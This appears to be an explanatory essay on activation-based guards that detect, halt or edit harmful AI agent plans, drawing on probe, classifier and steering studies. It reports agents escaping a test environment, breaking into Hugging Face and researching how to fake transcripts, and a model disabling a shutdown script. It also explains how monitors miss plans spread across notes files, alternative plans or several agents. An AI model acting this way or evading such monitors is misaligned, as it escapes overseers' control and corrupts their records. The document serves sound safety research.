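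Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help it catch violations. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the difference. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helped.

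In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. But the agents had also researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, and the evaluation organisation METR found small-scale fakery in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The incident still supports output-level checks at least as much as internal ones, because the failure OpenAI describes is that the monitor was not running.

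### The guard's five tasks

A guard on plans would run alongside the model and try to stop a harmful plan before the model carried it out. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's user accounts and begins to represent sending a password to an outsider. The guard would have to:

1. Read the activations at chosen layers while the agent works.
2. Recognise that they represent something the agent is going to do, and not something it has merely read about.
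3. Judge whether the action would be harmful in this context, since the company might have asked the agent to send a new contractor a temporary password.
4. Edit the plan, halt the agent, or pass the case to a person or a stronger monitor.
5. Check what the agent does next.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built systems for real traffic that do parts of what a runtime guard on plans would need to do. These systems look for harmful requests and answers, but they don't edit plans.

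### Reading activations at low cost

The first task is the closest to being solved. A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation h by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

If h has 4,000 entries, the probe needs about 4,000 multiplications, while a model with eight billion parameters needs billions to produce one token. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

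Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as a Gemini model instructed to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind used the findings when it deployed such probes in Gemini.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system screens every exchange with a linear probe and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. This took less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run a classifier based on Claude Haiku 3.5 on every exchange. In a trial on production traffic, the system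 flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Richer readings take more compute. If an NLA like the ones Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built writes 300 tokens about each activation, describing the activation at every token of a 1,000-token answer would take 300,000 tokens. A guard could practically do this only at moments that a less compute-intensive detector had already picked out.

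### Recognising a plan and not just a topic

The Gemini probes monitor only prompts. They can detect a user's request for an attack, but Kramár and colleagues did not test them on a plan that an agent forms by itself during an innocent task. The probes' error rates still show which parts of recognition are hard. The table compares a simple probe that averages over all tokens, the improved probe that the team selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

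| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks that develop over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
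| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because the rest of the text diluted the signal. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. The average is 0.2 if 20 of 100 tokens are harmful, but almost −1 if 20 of 900,000 are. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which is 5 in both cases.

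Taking the highest score creates the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One variant that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts. A guard would face the same trade-off, because an agent's record can be very long. The selected probe also missed about a quarter of the attacks that develop over several turns. These attacks resemble a plan that takes shape gradually, so a guard might miss such plans too.

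Anthropic's probe scores an answer while the model writes it, which is closer to what a guard on plans would do. But Cunningham and colleagues trained it to concentrate on the tokens that matter most for the classification, so it can confidently classify the beginning of an exchange as harmless when only the later text makes the exchange harmful. This suits a filter, which can wait for the harmful part, but a plan detector would have to flag the harmless-looking beginning because of what the model is about to do.

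Training such a detector would require examples that start the same way and differ only in what comes later. For example, an agent might copy files to back them up in one run and copy the same files to send them to an outsider in another. A probe that distinguished the two runs while the agent was still copying would be detecting more than the topic. It could still rely on a clue in the instructions, so researchers would have to hold the instructions constant or edit the representation and see whether the later action changed.

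Good examples of harmful plans are hard to find, so detectors that need no labelled examples are attractive. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons in open-weights models by looking at what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

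Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. But in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's contribution is easy to read in both cases, but a guard that used it alone could not tell a cyberattack from a Bible lesson.

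### Judging harm when harm is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful cases are rare. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million requests are harmful, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009 per cent.

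These numbers are invented but not pessimistic. The selected Gemini probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short requests, seven times the rate in the example. To limit this problem, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when tuning their detectors.

Both companies deal with false alarms by passing doubtful cases to a more accurate second stage. If that stage confirms 90 per cent of the true alarms in the example and 1 per cent of the false ones, 81 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, which a team could review. This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found some support for this, as their probes seemed to pick up signals that the separate classifiers missed. In the Gemini study, a probe that referred about 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error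 rate than either had alone, although the margins of error were wide.

The second stage is harder to build for plans. In both systems it includes a language model that reads text, and an unwritten plan provides none. The guard could give the second stage an NLA description of the plan, but those descriptions can be wrong about the model's motive, which is the thing in question. Or the guard could let the agent continue until it writes something, which gives up part of the advantage of early detection.

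Context also matters more for plans than for requests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. A guard that detected this plan would have identified the action correctly, but the model's written reasoning indicated that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so no internal edit was needed.

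### Halting a model, or editing what it will do

A direction that is good for detecting a state may be useless for changing it. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Without Correction* on hallucinations, meaning false answers that a model presents as fact. They put 500 trivia questions to seven models, which had between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, and used the average difference between activations that preceded right and wrong answers as the direction. They added it at six strengths, at one layer and only at the position just before the answer. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

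The result is less damaging to plan-level intervention than it looks. A direction that stands for "this answer is probably wrong" doesn't contain the right answer, and a small model may not know it. A guard only has to prevent an action, which is easier. The rate was also exactly zero everywhere, which is odd because an edit that disturbs a model would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones by accident. The edit may have been too weak to change much, and Roy and colleagues say that steering at more layers or positions might work. Still, their experiment is a good reason not to assume that a working detector can be used to make a working edit.

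The study also compared an internal probe with the model's confidence in the words it wrote. In the five larger models, confidence predicted wrong answers better than the probe did. The probe's advantage was that it gave a signal before the first word of the answer, which a guard on plans would need, but this early signal was modest. It was clearly stronger before the answer than four tokens into it in only two of the seven models, and in only one after correcting for multiple tests.

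Halting is simpler than editing because it needs only the detector. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) applies halting to prefilling, an attack in which someone writes the start of the model's answer so that the model continues as if it had already agreed to help. A probe examines the activations during the first few tokens the model writes itself, and the system stops generation if those activations indicate harm. Together with a second defence that acts on the prompt, this reduced the attack's success rate from 68 to 8 per cent in a Mistral model and from 53 to 0 per cent in a Llama model.

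That study also compared the probe's direction with the direction researchers steer along to make models refuse. In six of seven models, the absolute cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04, compared with an average of about 0.012 for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The probe and the steering therefore used almost entirely different parts of the activation. The halt still worked because it didn't require the probe's direction to have any effect on the model.

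Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, build both detection and response into the model's weights. Developers train the model to redirect activations that lead to harmful text, and its output then tends to break down. Like a runtime guard, circuit breakers act during generation, but developers choose the response during training and can't fit it to a particular case. Circuit breakers also don't give the model a better plan to follow. Kramár and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, say they add monitors because current ways of training models to reject harmful requests are not robust enough.

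A guard might eventually use neurons to both detect and edit plans, since each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when active. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. However, they measured changes in general behaviour, while a guard would need to change one planned action without affecting the rest of the task.

False alarms are harder to notice if the guard edits plans instead of halting tasks. In the earlier calculation, a guard that halted on every alarm would stop about 10,000 harmless tasks, and users would complain. If it edited instead, it would change those tasks without telling anyone, so some results would be subtly wrong and the company might not find out. An edit also has to be made at the right token position and layers, which vary between models, and at a strength that works without damaging the text.

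Stopping an agent partway through a task can do more damage than letting it finish, for example if it has moved half of a database. A guard for agents would therefore need to pause them in a safe state or act before the first step that is hard to reverse.

### Checking whether the action worked

A guard can't use the same probe to decide on an edit and then confirm that it worked. If the edit ablates the probe's own direction, w, then the edited activation h′ satisfies w · h′ = 0 whatever the agent does next. The probe's score therefore falls even if the plan remains in other directions or returns in later layers. A probe with a different direction might also fail on edited activations, because it was trained on unedited ones. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* uses a probe trained on unsteered activations alongside a steering method, and does not establish how the steering affects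 the probe.

The safer check is behaviour, and how well an edit does there depends heavily on the structure of the plan. Assume that a guard has a 70 per cent chance of blocking any given step, and that the attempts succeed or fail independently. If a plan has five steps and needs all of them, it gets through only when the guard fails five times:

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8 per cent blocked

Now suppose the agent has three alternative plans, and any one of them is enough. The guard has to block all three, with one attempt at each:

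0.7³ ≈ 34 per cent blocked

When researchers suppressed a model's plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the model used "habit" instead. An agent could likewise switch to a second harmful plan when a guard blocks the first. A test in which the agent has only one way to do harm could therefore make a guard look far better than it is, because the same guard might fail when the agent has other options.

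The assumption of independence matters as much as the 70 per cent. A guard that fails at one step because it has no feature for the plan will probably fail at the other four for the same reason. If all its attempts succeed or fail together, it blocks 70 per cent of plans whether it checks one step or five. A developer would reach the upper end of 99.8 per cent only with detectors that fail for different reasons.

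Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. These were the models that most often tried to work out what was expected of them in an evaluation. The company also warns that a newer model may recognise that an environment is artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous model. A developer would need to measure a guard on real tasks as well, where harmful plans should be rare, so collecting enough of them would take a long time.

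### Why agents are harder than poems

An agent's plan need not be contained in any single activation. When a model writes a couplet, it uses only a few dozen tokens, and the representation of the rhyme stays in the network's memory until the model uses it. An agent may work for hours, running a forward pass (one run of the computation through all the layers) for each token, and reading files, calling tools and writing notes to itself between passes.

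Suppose an agent plans to collect passwords and send them out at the end of a long task. At step 5, it writes "collect credentials, then upload" in a notes file. If the guard removes the plan from the activations at step 6, the agent can read the file at step 40 and form the plan again. To prevent this, the guard would have to edit the file as well, or detect the plan each time it reappeared. An output-level check might work better here, because the plan is now in readable text.

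In other cases there is no plan to find at the start of a task. An agent may search a folder for an ordinary reason, come across a password in a file, and only then see that it could log in to another system. No activation represented the login before the agent opened the file, so a guard has to keep checking for plans throughout the task.

Repeated checks add up. If a guard has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent at each step and checks 200 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task is

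1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

again assuming independent errors. A rate that seems low for single answers would interrupt nearly one long task in five.

Several agents can also share a plan, and if each agent knows only its own part, no single set of activations contains the whole plan. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used a message board. Investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and the board. According to Henry, METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability", and METR could not run the main model afterwards. He concludes that nobody read the model's internals, though it may have been possible to do so. But he also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who say that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including those involving agents and long chains of reasoning.

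None of the edits in the earlier sections changed an ordered plan that an agent carried out over several actions, so building a guard that edits such plans would mean extrapolating from much smaller results. Companies already halt single exchanges based on a model's internal signals, and a guard that halts an agent this way would extend that practice.

### How much of the model a guard has to understand

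Researchers who favour internal monitoring expect what models write to become less useful as evidence, and want alternatives ready before then. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work to research that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention and finding out why it happened. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes the larger hope as something like a constant brain scan of every model in use, but says the field is very far from it.

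Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year earlier. They gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering, which still seemed far off, and now judge methods by whether they help with a specific task. They had expected probes built on sparse-autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but found that mostly they did not. They still value such features for finding things nobody was looking for, including implicit planning. They recommend that researchers who already know what they want to detect collect examples of it and try simple methods first.

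Reading activations can still be useful. Several of the post's writers, including Nanda, also built the Gemini probes, and the post's main example of success is an internal edit similar to the one in the blackmail scenario. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour in their existing tests rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. The researchers learned from this that the tests had been misleading, without needing a full account of the model.

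Some readers of the post objected that the field was settling for small gains. One argued that people who start with a practical goal rarely make the most important scientific advances, and that safety researchers risked forgetting that a deep understanding of intelligence was possible. The post concedes that undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries, but says that too many people already prefer it.

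Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and he now thinks about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

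Nanda's reply in the same article also applies to plans. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a dangerous plan only when it is active together with a neuron for socks, so labeling each neuron correctly would not reveal the plan. Lindsey and colleagues similarly doubted that each complex plan could have a feature of its own. Better labels for the parts would help a guard with its first task and some of its second, but the guard would still need information about how the parts combine.

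Doubts about reverse-engineering matter much more for a guard that edits plans than for one that halts the agent. To halt the agent, a guard needs a signal that reliably comes before harm, and developers can measure that reliability on past cases even if nobody can explain the signal. Editing a plan also requires knowing which part of the activation causes the harmful step and what the agent will do once that part is removed.
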